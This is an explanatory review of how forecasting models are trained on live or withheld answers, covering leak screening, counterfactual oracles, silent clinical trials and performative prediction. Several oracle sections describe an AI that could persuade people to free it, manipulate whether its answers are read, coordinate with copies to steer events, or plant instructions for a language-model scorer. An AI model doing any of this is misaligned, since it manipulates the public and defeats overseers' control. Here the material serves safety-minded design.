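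Live search reaches more pages than an archive, but those pages have to be screened. In FABench, a language model reviews each page for information from after the forecast date, without seeing the question or the answer. Wang and colleagues report that the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. They also had it review 3,087 pages twice, once with little reasoning and once with more, and the decisions agreed for 95.7% of them. Only 14 pages passed the review with less reasoning but failed the one with more. Since the same model did both reviews, it could have missed the same leaks twice. The forecasts are better evidence of how well the screening worked. No model's Brier Index was more than 1.5 points higher with the screened web than with the archive.

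*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also withholds the question and answer from its reviewer. In an audit of the search results that passed review, 1.37% contained leaks. That share is small, but a model in training may run many thousands of searches, and the searches that find the remaining leaks earn the highest reward.

Some trainers screen questions instead of pages. Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 flag questions whose news stories contained information from after the forecast date, and removed those questions from the test set. This keeps the leaks from inflating the reported score, but training on any such question would still reward the model for using the leaked information.

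### Filters that know the answer

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a filter the question, the forecast date and the actual answer. The filter removes anything dated after the forecast and anything that states or strongly implies the answer. This catches pages that a date filter misses, such as Yahoo Finance's tables of past share prices, which have an old date but include prices up to the day someone opens them. On 61 questions, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

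Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate evidence. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can block an old article that merely hints at the right answer. Wang and colleagues give one example, a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement.

Such a filter removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones. Suppose ten articles discuss a merger before the regulator's decision, and six expect approval while four expect a ban. The filter removes half of the articles that turn out to be right. If the regulator approves the merger, the model finds three articles expecting approval and four expecting a ban. If the regulator bans it, the model finds six expecting approval and two expecting a ban. A model that goes with the majority is wrong both times. A model trained in this environment can learn to predict the opposite of the majority view, because the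 missing articles reveal the outcome. That habit would make its forecasts worse on the live web, where articles aren't filtered this way.

Chai and colleagues found that scores obtained with their filter correlate strongly with scores on live questions. The filter may therefore be good enough for comparing models that never trained with it, but the correlation is weak evidence of what a model would learn from training with it.

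A reviewer who doesn't know the answer can't pick out correct predictions, but withholding edited pages can still bias the evidence, because events affect which pages people edit. For example, if a company updates a product announcement only when the launch happens on time, the reviewer will withhold the page after an on-time launch, and the model will see it after a delay. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the original version of an edited article pointed to the wrong outcome, so removing the article spares the forecaster a mistake it might have made at the time. Using a copy saved before the forecast date avoids both problems, but it doesn't help if the model already remembers the outcome.

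## Live predictions that nobody reads until the event is settled

The answer to a live question can't leak, because no news report, search ranking or training text can contain the result of a vote that hasn't taken place. Live questions therefore don't need the filters and saved copies that old ones do. But people can still react to a live forecast, so the trainers have to hide it until the event is over, and if they hide every forecast, nobody can use the system.

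### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about such a system: at least one possible answer would persuade people to set it free, and it would get the highest possible reward if they did. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes that temptation, but also any reason to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward for accuracy only in a few episodes that nobody sees. It works like this:

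1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The probability of hiding it is small.
3. If the draw hides the answer, no human ever sees it. An automated system stores it, waits until a source chosen in advance reports the value of F, and pays the oracle the score S(F, o).
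4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where E is the event that the draw hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the expected reward for an answer o is

𝔼(R | o) = P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o)

The episodes in which people read the answer contribute nothing to this sum. In the hidden episodes nobody reads o, so F has the same distribution whatever o is, and the second o after the bar can go. With the squared error as the score, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the rest splits into two parts, much like the Brier score in the first section:

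𝔼(R | o) = −P(E) · [(o − 𝔼(F | E))² + Var(F | E)]

The variance measures how unpredictable F is when nobody has read the answer. The oracle can't change it, so it does best by reducing the error to zero, which it does by answering o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The same holds for any strictly proper scoring rule. The probability of hiding the answer multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether that probability is 1% or 50%.

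In the bank-run example, publishing a forecast of 0 calmed depositors and got a better expected Brier score than the self-fulfilling forecast of 1/3. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% when depositors see no forecast. In a hidden episode, the answer 10% has the best expected Brier score, 0.090, compared with 0.100 for the answer 0 and 0.144 for 1/3. Publishing a 0 would still calm depositors, but that effect can't improve the score of a forecast they don't see until the event is settled.

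This works only if the oracle can neither affect the draw through its answer nor predict the result. An answer that people read scores zero, so an oracle whose scores are otherwise negative would score higher if its answer could make people more likely to read it. If the oracle could predict that people would read an answer, every possible answer would earn the same zero, and it would have no incentive to choose an accurate one.

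Trainers have to choose questions that a program can settle even when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the draw hides the answer. Trainers can put several questions into one episode and add up the scores, as long as a single draw hides all the answers.

𝔼(F | E) also includes any reaction to the missing forecast. Depositors who expect a forecast every morning may panic on a day without one. This wouldn't give the oracle an incentive to distort its answer, since depositors see no forecast whatever it answered. But training on the hidden episodes would then teach it to predict what happens when an expected forecast is missing, rather than what would happen in a world without an oracle.

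### Training on a random sample of questions

The trainers might as well skip the episodes that always get zero reward, because those rewards contain no information about which answer was better. GRPO would compare four rewards of zero and make no update. An algorithm that compares each reward with a running average would still make updates, but they would cancel out on average and only add noise.

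The method then amounts to supervised learning on a random sample of questions. The model answers a stream of questions, and the trainers pick some at random as training examples, hide only the answers to those, wait for the outcomes and train on them. As with recorded outcomes, one result is enough to score any answer, so the trainers could even do without reinforcement learning.

The counterfactual oracle still has an advantage over training once on old questions and then freezing the model. Old questions become outdated as the world changes, and they may contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The oracle's training questions come from the same stream as the questions people ask, and a draw selects them after the model has answered. A model that behaves well on these hidden questions and can't tell which ones they are should behave the same way on the others. The outcomes can still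 differ between the two groups, because people read the answers in only one of them. When Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated profit forecasts for 26 invented companies, the error vanished only in the hidden episodes.

The supervised-learning view also makes the safety claim more modest, because training neither rewards nor penalizes an answer for its effect on readers. A persuasive and harmful message could in principle turn up by accident, and since its episode receives zero reward, the score would not discourage it.

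### A daily training loop

FutureWorld trains language models on live forecasts. Han and colleagues collect upcoming events from 72 websites and turn them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions a day. A language model removes questions that are impossible to settle, unimportant or unsafe to publish. The system then selects 500 of the remaining questions, spread evenly across subject areas.

At 20:00 the model starts on the day's questions. It makes four rollouts per question, and in each it has to search the web at least once and end with a probability. The system saves the complete rollouts to disk. At 20:30 the next evening, separate programs for each source website look up the results. The system then gives each stored rollout a reward equal to its negative Brier score, or −1 if the model gave no valid probability. GRPO uses these rewards to update the model, and the updated version answers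 the next batch.

Over five days, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable result at the scheduled time, which would leave about 320 of the 500. Waiting one more evening lowers the share to 20%, but Han and colleagues keep the daily schedule and discard questions whose results aren't available in time. Some results are missing because the event was postponed or canceled. If the source reports nothing in those cases, a question about whether the event will happen tomorrow is discarded only when the answer is no, and the model could learn to expect too few delays.

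Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two graphics processors. They saved a version of each model every day and had all the versions predict the same set of next-day questions. For all three models, accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from day to day, and calibration error fell. The final versions beat the originals in most subject areas. They plot these gains as curves but give no numbers, so it is hard to say how large the gains are. In another test, one of the models improved more over four days when it had more questions per day.

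A single day's questions are a weak test. On FutureWorld's own benchmark, six leading models all did much worse on the third of four days, apparently because the mix of questions had changed. The direction of the results is believable because it agrees with what other researchers found on recorded outcomes, but eight days of training are too few to show how far the improvement would go.

FutureWorld hides every training answer, so it has no random draw. Han and colleagues describe no step in which anyone publishes the forecasts or acts on them before the results are in. They chose live questions to keep the training up to date and to rule out leaked answers, and they don't present the secrecy as a safety measure. The risks they discuss include speculative trading and political targeting, but not forecasts that change their own outcomes. The secrecy is a by-product of storing the rollouts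 until the next evening. Somebody could publish each evening's forecasts without changing the training method, and the independence condition might then fail for share prices or political decisions.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, also known as shadow mode, a hospital runs a model on current patients but hides the predictions from their doctors. Hospitals usually do this to test a finished model before doctors use it, but the records are also suitable for training.

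*The silent trial* (2022) describes a silent trial of a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis in infants, a blockage that makes a kidney swell. On older data, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random infant with the condition above a random infant without it, was 0.90. In the silent trial it fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidneys and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. The doctors saw no predictions, so they can't have caused the earlier drop by successfully treating infants in response to them.

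Drops of this kind are common. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong results on old data often did not carry over to prospective or external tests. Exceptions included a model that performed steadily while the hospital monitored it in real time and withheld its output from clinicians. The review covers few live studies, and many of them are about radiology.

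Silent trials now include language models. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a system silently on 884 clinical notes over three months to find side effects of cancer drugs. On old notes, its F1 score, which falls from a maximum of 1 as missed cases and false alarms increase, was 0.92 for current side effects. In silent use it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones, although these two figures also cover labels for severity and cause. The system reads what doctors have already written, so the trial did not test forecasting.

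Secrecy matters more if the staff control the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a silent run at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. Over six months, a model predicted the length of stay at the start of 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. Clinicians who saw a prediction of five days might well plan the discharge for day five.

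### Patients whose doctors get no score

A silent trial hides every prediction. Once doctors rely on a model, a hospital can instead withhold scores for a random holdout group and keep using them for everyone else. This is closer to the counterfactual oracle, except that the hospital doesn't need to compute the hidden scores. In the pre-eclampsia example of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, women in the holdout group get no risk score at their first scan, and their doctors decide about aspirin as they would if the score didn't exist. The next version of the score is trained only on these women's records. Because the women can get the same treatments as other patients, the records show the risk under normal care without the score, not the risk without care.

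The objection is that the hospital withholds a score it believes is useful. Chislett and colleagues explain why the usual defense of randomized trials doesn't apply. In a drug trial, doctors are supposed to be unsure which treatment is better, but the hospital uses the score because it helps patients, so the holdout group can expect worse care on average. Patients might also reasonably expect their doctor to have the score, and nobody tells them otherwise.

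Asking for consent would partly answer this objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, and a score trained on them could be wrong for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also consider holding out whole hospitals or regions at random. Each doctor could then treat all patients alike, but the quality of care would depend on where people live.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that going without a holdout group can be less ethical than having one. An old score gets worse as the population changes, and a score retrained on treated patients underestimates their risk. Either way the whole population gets inaccurate scores, whereas a holdout group limits the harm to its own members. Chislett and colleagues agree that a hospital must either leave the score alone, update it without a holdout group or update it with one, and that each option violates some ethical principle.

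This reply is convincing about the total harm, but the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit. A woman in the holdout group will have given birth before the better score exists. That seems acceptable if the likely harm is small, and Chislett and colleagues take roughly this view. They can imagine a holdout group for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because it predicts a year ahead and is only one of many things a family doctor considers. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, they consider holdout groups a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because a missed warning could kill someone.

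Silent trials raise the same problem in a milder form. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) points out that withholding predictions doctors could act on complicates both consent and the assumption that neither group is worse off. Anyone running a counterfactual oracle for flood warnings would face this problem too. They could exempt urgent questions from the draw, but the model would then get no training on them.

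### What gets out of a withheld rollout

The independence condition allows outsiders to know the question, and even that a model is working on it, as long as they see nothing that depends on the model's reasoning. Several things in a typical rollout do depend on that reasoning.

Search queries are the most obvious way for information about a prediction to get out before the event is settled. Each evening FutureWorld runs four rollouts on each of 500 questions, and every rollout sends at least one query to the outside search service Serper, for a total of at least 2,000. A model's query about a bank's hidden losses contains no probability, but it gives a clue to its prediction. This is harmless for most questions, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, because nobody at a search company can change the outcome. It would matter for a question about which name people will search for most often,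 because the model's own searches would count towards the result.

GRPO removes part of this incentive. All four rollouts share one outcome, so a search that makes the event easier to predict improves all four scores, and any equal gain cancels out when GRPO compares them. But a rollout still gains if its searches push the event towards its own answer and away from the other three. The trainers can prevent this by limiting searches to a frozen archive, saved when they ask the question.

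Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their proof that nobody can manipulate the automated scorer. That is a strong assumption if the scorer is a language model that reads a written answer, because the answer could contain instructions to the scorer. A simpler scorer can be manipulated in fewer ways. FutureWorld's scorer applies a formula to a number between 0 and 1, and the programs that look up the results don't need to see that number. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, similarly protects human readers by choosing only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Neither precaution helps if the model can edit the page that reports the result, so a model in training should be able to search the web but not post on it.

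The people who run the system may also see its predictions before the outcomes are known. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a silent model in Amsterdam that calculates each morning, for every cardiology outpatient due that day, the risk of an unplanned admission or death within two years. The scores are stored in the electronic health record, where they are accessible for research but not for care. They stay separate from the outcomes only if nobody who sees a patient's score acts on it during those two years.

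Even a well-meant exception can distort training. The surgical patients in the earlier example have a 40% risk of a complication without the drug and a 10% risk with it. A researcher who can see the log might call the ward whenever a hidden prediction is above 30%, and the ward would then give the drug, cutting the risk to 10%.

| Hidden prediction | Does the researcher call? | Patient's risk | Expected Brier score |
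|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 40% | 0.250 |
| 31% | Yes | 10% | 0.134 |
| 40% | Yes | 10% | 0.180 |

Lower scores are better, so training would move the predictions to just above 30%, which isn't the patients' risk with the drug or without it. Here the incentive happens to benefit the patients, but the scoring rule would also reward any other reaction to a prediction that makes the outcome more predictable. Leaving these patients out of the training data wouldn't help, because training would then never correct predictions above 30%. The hospital has to keep the log closed until the outcome is known, or base its interventions on something other than the hidden prediction.

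### When another model answers the same question

Hiding one model's answer achieves little if people read another model's answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise this problem for someone who runs two oracles. When the draw hides the first oracle's answer, the obvious next step is to ask the second. But the first oracle may predict this. Its best answer is then 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected value if nobody reads its answer but people may read the second oracle's. The owners wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value if nobody reads either answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first answer.

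Two companies could end up in this position without ever talking to each other. Suppose both have an oracle that forecasts the bank run, each hides 1% of its answers at random, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. The chance of a run is 10% if they see none, and 10% plus 0.7 times the forecast if they see one. When the first company hides an answer, depositors can still read the other company's forecast 99 times out of 100. If both oracles give their best answers, each must answer

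p = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99 × p

which gives p ≈ 0.33. That is almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast, although both companies have carefully hidden the answers they train on. Without either oracle the risk would be 10%.

So far neither oracle has a reason to manipulate anyone, because neither can affect the other's answer. This changes if they are copies of the same model and each reasons that the other will answer as it does. An oracle that answers 0 then expects its copy's published answer to be 0 too, which would calm the depositors. Its expected score is again about 0.10, compared with 0.22 for answering one third, so the incentive that the hiding was supposed to remove returns. Reinforcement learning would reward such answers only if the two copies' answers vary together, for instance because both work from the same notes.

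The remedy is to use one random draw to hide every model's answer to a question. E₁ and E₂ are then the same event, and each model is trained on what happens when nobody reads any of the answers. Two companies could take the draw from a public random number that appears after both models have answered, so that neither answer can depend on the result. They would have to apply the draw to events rather than to the wording of questions, because a forecast that the bank's share price will collapse can start a run just as well as a forecast of the run itself.

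A competitor who refuses to take part will keep publishing forecasts. The other models can still train without an incentive to steer the event, as long as those forecasts don't depend on the models' hidden answers. The models will learn how likely a run is among depositors who read the competitor's forecasts, so their estimates will apply to the bank's real depositors as long as the competitor stays in business.

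## How accuracy changes once the answers are read

A forecaster that trains on withheld answers learns what happens when nobody reads its forecasts. Once users read the forecasts and act on them, the conditions are no longer the ones it learned to predict. Forecasters trained on recorded outcomes or in a frozen archive have the same problem, because nobody in the past could react to a model that didn't exist yet. This distribution shift is unusual because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it, putting the model into use changes the data. The inputs can change as well as the outcomes. Loan applicants who know that a model rates them may rearrange their finances to get a better rating, and the model then receives files unlike any it trained on.

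### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the effect in their simulation of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers do read a forecast, the company's profit becomes

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

So a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 6. The oracle is a small neural network that gets feedback only when the random draw withholds its answer. With enough of these episodes, it learns to forecast exactly 6 for this company and its error on withheld answers falls to zero, but its error on published answers levels off well above zero.

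The mean squared error levels off near 19.1, a figure calculated from the stated rule, not measured in the experiment. If u is the undisturbed profit, a published forecast of u leads to a profit of 1.3u, an error of 0.3u. The average of u² over the 26 companies is 212.5, and 0.09 × 212.5 is 19.1. The square root of that is 4.4, which is large for companies whose undisturbed profit averages 12.5. More training of the same kind wouldn't help, since the oracle already predicts the hidden episodes perfectly.

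The forecast that comes true after publication solves f = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6f, which gives 10.5. Publishing this accurate forecast changes the outcome more than publishing the inaccurate forecast of 6. It raises the company's profit by 75%, compared with 30% for the inaccurate one.

### Four probabilities for one event

The same thing happens with the probability of a yes-or-no event. In the linear model from the first section, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, so that publishing an answer p makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.3p. Suppose also that publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing 0, so the probability is 30% when nobody sees a forecast.

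A model trained on withheld answers learns to predict 0.30. If someone publishes that prediction, the probability rises to 0.39. The self-fulfilling forecast is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. Training on published answers would lead to a third value, p = 0.375, because that minimizes the expected Brier score, 0.3 − 0.3p + 0.4p².

| Published answer | Where it comes from | Event's probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
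|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | Training on withheld answers | 0.390 | 0.2460 |
| 0.375 | Training on published answers | 0.413 | 0.2438 |
| 0.429 | Self-fulfilling forecast | 0.429 | 0.2449 |

The 0.30 is useful to someone deciding whether to publish a forecast, since it gives the probability if they don't. An insurer who knows that a newspaper has printed 30% should use 0.39 but has to keep that number private, because if the newspaper printed a correction to 39%, the probability would move to 41.7%. Only 0.429 would still be accurate after the newspaper's readers saw it. The 0.375 gets the best score, but it isn't the event's probability with or without publication.

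Even so, 0.375 misses the resulting probability by less than 4 percentage points, while the withheld answer misses by 9 once people read it. Removing the incentive to influence the event has made the public forecast less accurate in this example. In the bank-run example, where the influence was much stronger, it would make the forecast more accurate, because the withheld answer of 10% would miss by 7 points after publication and the best-scoring answer of 0 would miss by 10. Withholding answers during training removes a bad incentive, but that is no reason to expect it to produce accurate public forecasts as well.

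A worse score after release is also easy to misread, because it can come mostly from the event becoming harder to predict. The withheld answer has an expected Brier score of 0.210 when nobody reads it and 0.246 when people do. Only 0.008 of that 0.036 increase comes from the forecast being wrong. The rest arises because people reading the answer raises the event's chance from 30% to 39%, which makes the outcome less certain.

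### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Accuracy after publication may not be the right aim. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* uses a cancer model like the one described earlier, which correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. A hospital gives radiotherapy only to the patients who the model predicts will live longest. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom it helps.

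Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Before the hospital adopts the model, it treats everybody.

| Tumor growth | Patients | Alive after six months if treated | Alive after six months if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Fast | 100 | 50 | 25 |

Once the hospital treats only the patients with slow-growing tumors, 25 more of the other patients die within six months. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because the two groups now differ more. The study's own simulations also produced increases of more than 0.1, and the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose even when treatment effects were not extreme.

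A useful model can also appear less accurate once people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) discusses early-warning systems for students at risk of dropping out. If such a system works, the students it flags get help and stay in school, which makes its warnings look like mistakes. A hospital or school that monitored only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a useful one. According to the medical study, American and European regulators risk making this error because the monitoring they plan seems to focus on predictive performance.

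Checking calibration would expose the model in the table, which gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 50% chance of survival when only 25% now survive, but it would not expose every harmful forecast. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 40%. If the forecast for these patients is 50%, doctors treat them and half survive, but if it is 25%, doctors don't treat them and a quarter survive. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, so both are perfectly calibrated after publication. The 25% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.188, against 0.250), so training on published answers would favor it even though fewer patients survive.

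A model trained on withheld answers learns 50% here, because the hospital treats everybody when it has no forecast. This is a strong point in favor of withholding, but it depends on what the hospital did before it had forecasts. If the hospital had never treated these patients, the model would learn 25%, and doctors who read the forecast would see no reason to start treating them.

The medical study recommends predicting each patient's outcome under each treatment. A doctor who reads "50% with radiotherapy, 25% without" can see how much difference the treatment makes, whereas either number alone could mislead. To test whether a model helps, the study recommends giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

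### Questions that readers barely affect

The simplest way to avoid the gap between withheld and published answers is to ask only questions whose outcomes hardly depend on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this for their low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. They also allow questions where publication changes the outcome but not which answer is best. For instance, if the oracle publishes forecasts for all 26 companies, every profit rises by 30% and the ranking stays the same, so an investor still learns which company will earn most. This would fail if the oracle published only one forecast, because a company due to earn 20 would then earn 26 and overtake the one due to earn 25. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

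A shorter time horizon can help. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before new public health measures would have had much effect on the numbers.

An answer's influence also depends on who gives it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite evidence that price predictions on the property website Zillow affect what houses sell for, and note that a forecaster without economic power may have no such effect. A question that is safe for an obscure model can therefore become unsafe once the model is popular. In the linear example, b must be below about 0.03 for the withheld answer to stay within one percentage point of the truth after publication.

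This approach works well for the weather in Dallas and for many sports results. It rules out questions about bank runs, epidemics and house prices, where people want forecasts because they can do something about the outcome.

### Publishing the forecast for a world without it

Alternatively, the forecaster can publish the withheld answer with its condition attached, as in "30% if nobody publishes a forecast." That statement stays correct after everyone has read it, because it applies only to the case where no forecast is published. A town council deciding whether to issue a flood warning needs this kind of answer, to know how many people would be in danger without a warning.

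A forecast that assumes nobody will read it is less useful to people who have already heard the warning, because they have to work out for themselves how everyone else will react. Many will overlook the label stating this assumption and read 30% as an ordinary forecast. The label is also hard to check. Events with a published 30% would happen 39% of the time, so an honest forecaster would look badly calibrated. Only further questions with withheld answers can show whether the 30% was right.

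Bengio and colleagues propose a system that uses the same baseline to decide whether to publish an answer. It compares the predicted risk of harm with and without publication, and withholds the answer if publishing it would add too much risk.

### Predicting the effect of publication

A forecaster could also take its readers into account openly. Bengio and colleagues write the condition that such a forecast should meet as

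q = Q(y | x, do(q))

Here Q is the model's probability for the event y in the context x, and do(q) means the system publishes the answer q. A published forecast has to equal the model's prediction of what happens once people have read it. In this design, the model only answers what-if questions, and a separate program that people can inspect decides what to publish.

In the linear example, the program could start from the withheld answer, 0.30. The model predicts that the event's probability would be 0.39 if the system published 0.30. The program then tries 0.39, which gives 0.417, and 0.417, which gives 0.425. The numbers converge to 0.429, and readers see only that final number. The search converges whenever a change in the published answer causes a smaller change in the probability.

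Teaching the model how publishing a forecast affects the outcome is the hard part, because withheld answers contain no examples of this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' method treats the published forecast as another input and needs records in which similar cases received different forecasts. A counterfactual oracle randomly hides some answers and shows others, which supplies a little of this variation, but not enough.

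The company due to earn 6 shows why. An analyst knows that it earns 6 after silence and 7.8 after a forecast of 6. If the analyst assumes that silence works like a forecast of 0, they will conclude from the extra 1.8 that each unit of forecast adds 0.3 to the profit. The self-fulfilling forecast would then be 6/0.7, or about 8.6. But a company with that forecast earns 9.3, because each unit actually adds 0.6. The analyst needs a second published forecast to find this slope. If a forecast of 7 leads to a profit of 8.4, the analyst can calculate the slope of 0.6 and the correct self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5.

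To learn how people react, somebody therefore has to publish forecasts that differ at least slightly from the model's best estimate. That is acceptable when forecasting company profits in a simulation, but much less so when forecasting bank runs. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Their proposal is theoretical, and it is unclear how much a model could learn about panicking depositors from such simple cases.

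### When no forecast fits, or several do

There may be no q that meets the condition, even if the model can predict perfectly how its readers will react. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that accurate public forecasts can exist if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps.

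Thresholds cause such jumps. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government orders social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain to happen. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to a wave, so any published number is wrong by at least 50 points. When no consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues would publish the one that comes closest to being consistent, which here is an unhelpful 50%.

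Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome for each possible reaction, such as a wave if the government doesn't order distancing and no wave if it does. This pair of forecasts is correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several scenarios of future air pollution. The method works only if the listed reactions include every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If people also stay at home because they have read the forecast, the forecast for "no distancing order" can be wrong again.

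Even when no consistent forecast exists, the error can be small. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. Every forecast is therefore off by just one point, and a forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average. Perdomo proves that some randomized forecast can pass such tests of calibration however people react, and gives an efficient way to find it. However, the method has to learn from published forecasts and their results.

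These randomized forecasts are calibrated but nearly worthless, since they are always about 50% and have a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 0% makes the event's probability 1%, and one who publishes 100% makes it 99%. Both get a Brier score of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer events as well as describe them. That follows if only the score matters, but the people affected will usually care whether the event almost always or almost never happens, which the score doesn't reflect.

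The condition can also have several solutions. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of the bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. The Brier score doesn't favor calm (10%) over panic (90%), because both have an expected score of 0.09. A program that started from the withheld answer and ran repeated what-if queries would reach 10% if it started below 60% and 90% if it started above. The result would then depend on how worried depositors were before anyone published a forecast.

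Bengio and colleagues want people to make this choice by explicit rules that others can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. That seems right for the bank run, since hardly anybody wants a panic and a forecast of 10% would be as accurate as one of 90%. An election is harder. If voters like to back a winner, a forecast of either 40% or 60% for the same candidate might come true, and whoever picks one helps to decide the election. An auditor could confirm that the forecaster followed its rule, but no rule for picking between the two forecasts would be neutral between the candidates.

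## How influence can return through retraining, model selection and generalization

A forecaster earns no reward for trying to affect an outcome its answer can't change, but this holds only within each episode. A forecaster in regular use goes through many training runs, and between them people read its answers, compare it with other versions and collect new records. Each of these steps can let the effects of its answers back into training, even if every episode meets the independence condition. The model may also do things in use that training never rewarded.

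### Retraining after publication

In the earlier example, publishing a forecast p makes an event's probability 0.3 + 0.3p. A model trained on withheld answers learns to predict 30%. Its owners publish that forecast, and events of this kind then happen 39% of the time. A year later they train a new version on the year's results. Those events are over and the new version can't change them, so its best answer is 39%, which the owners also publish.

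| Training round | Forecast the model learns | Event's probability once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 42.8% |

The forecasts approach 42.9%, the self-fulfilling value. In the previous section, a program reached this number by asking what-if questions before it published anything, but here the public experiences every step. The forecasts have raised the event's chance from 30% to almost 43%, even though no episode rewarded influence.

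Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain why this drift differs from a search for the most predictable world. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust a model, even though that quantity depends on the model. Training on historical data has the same effect, because the model's answers cannot change the recorded outcomes.

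The Brier score shows what the stop-gradient removes. Let q be the event's probability after people have read the forecast p. If p rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) · dq/dp

where dq/dp is the forecast's influence on the event. The left-hand term comes from the forecaster's error, and the right-hand term comes from moving the event. Records contain no trace of how q would have moved, so training on them uses only the left-hand term, which is zero when p = q. Any forecast at which retraining comes to rest is therefore self-fulfilling. The research literature calls such a forecast performatively stable, and calls the forecast with the best score after publication performatively optimal.

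In the bank-run example, the two terms push the forecast in opposite directions. If the model starts at 10%, the chance of a run when depositors see no forecast, retraining moves its forecast to 17%, 22%, 25% and eventually 33%. Its expected Brier score after publication worsens from 0.146 to 0.222. A learner optimizing for predictability would instead have moved to 0%, which scores 0.100. Retraining therefore doesn't steer the forecast toward a better score, but it still leaves depositors worse off because their risk of a run more than triples.

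Like the search through what-if questions, retraining settles if a change in the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount. It may never settle if the probability jumps at a sharp threshold. In the earlier Covid-19 example, a model trained on a year without forecasts predicts a wave with 100% probability. Publishing that forecast triggers distancing, which prevents the wave, so the next version predicts 0%. The wave then comes, and the version after that predicts 100% again.

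If several forecasts are self-fulfilling, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one the model reaches. Treutlein and Hudson prefer this to having the model choose among them for its own ends, though they think the safest forecasters predict only things they can't influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also make this argument in their paper on scoring rules.

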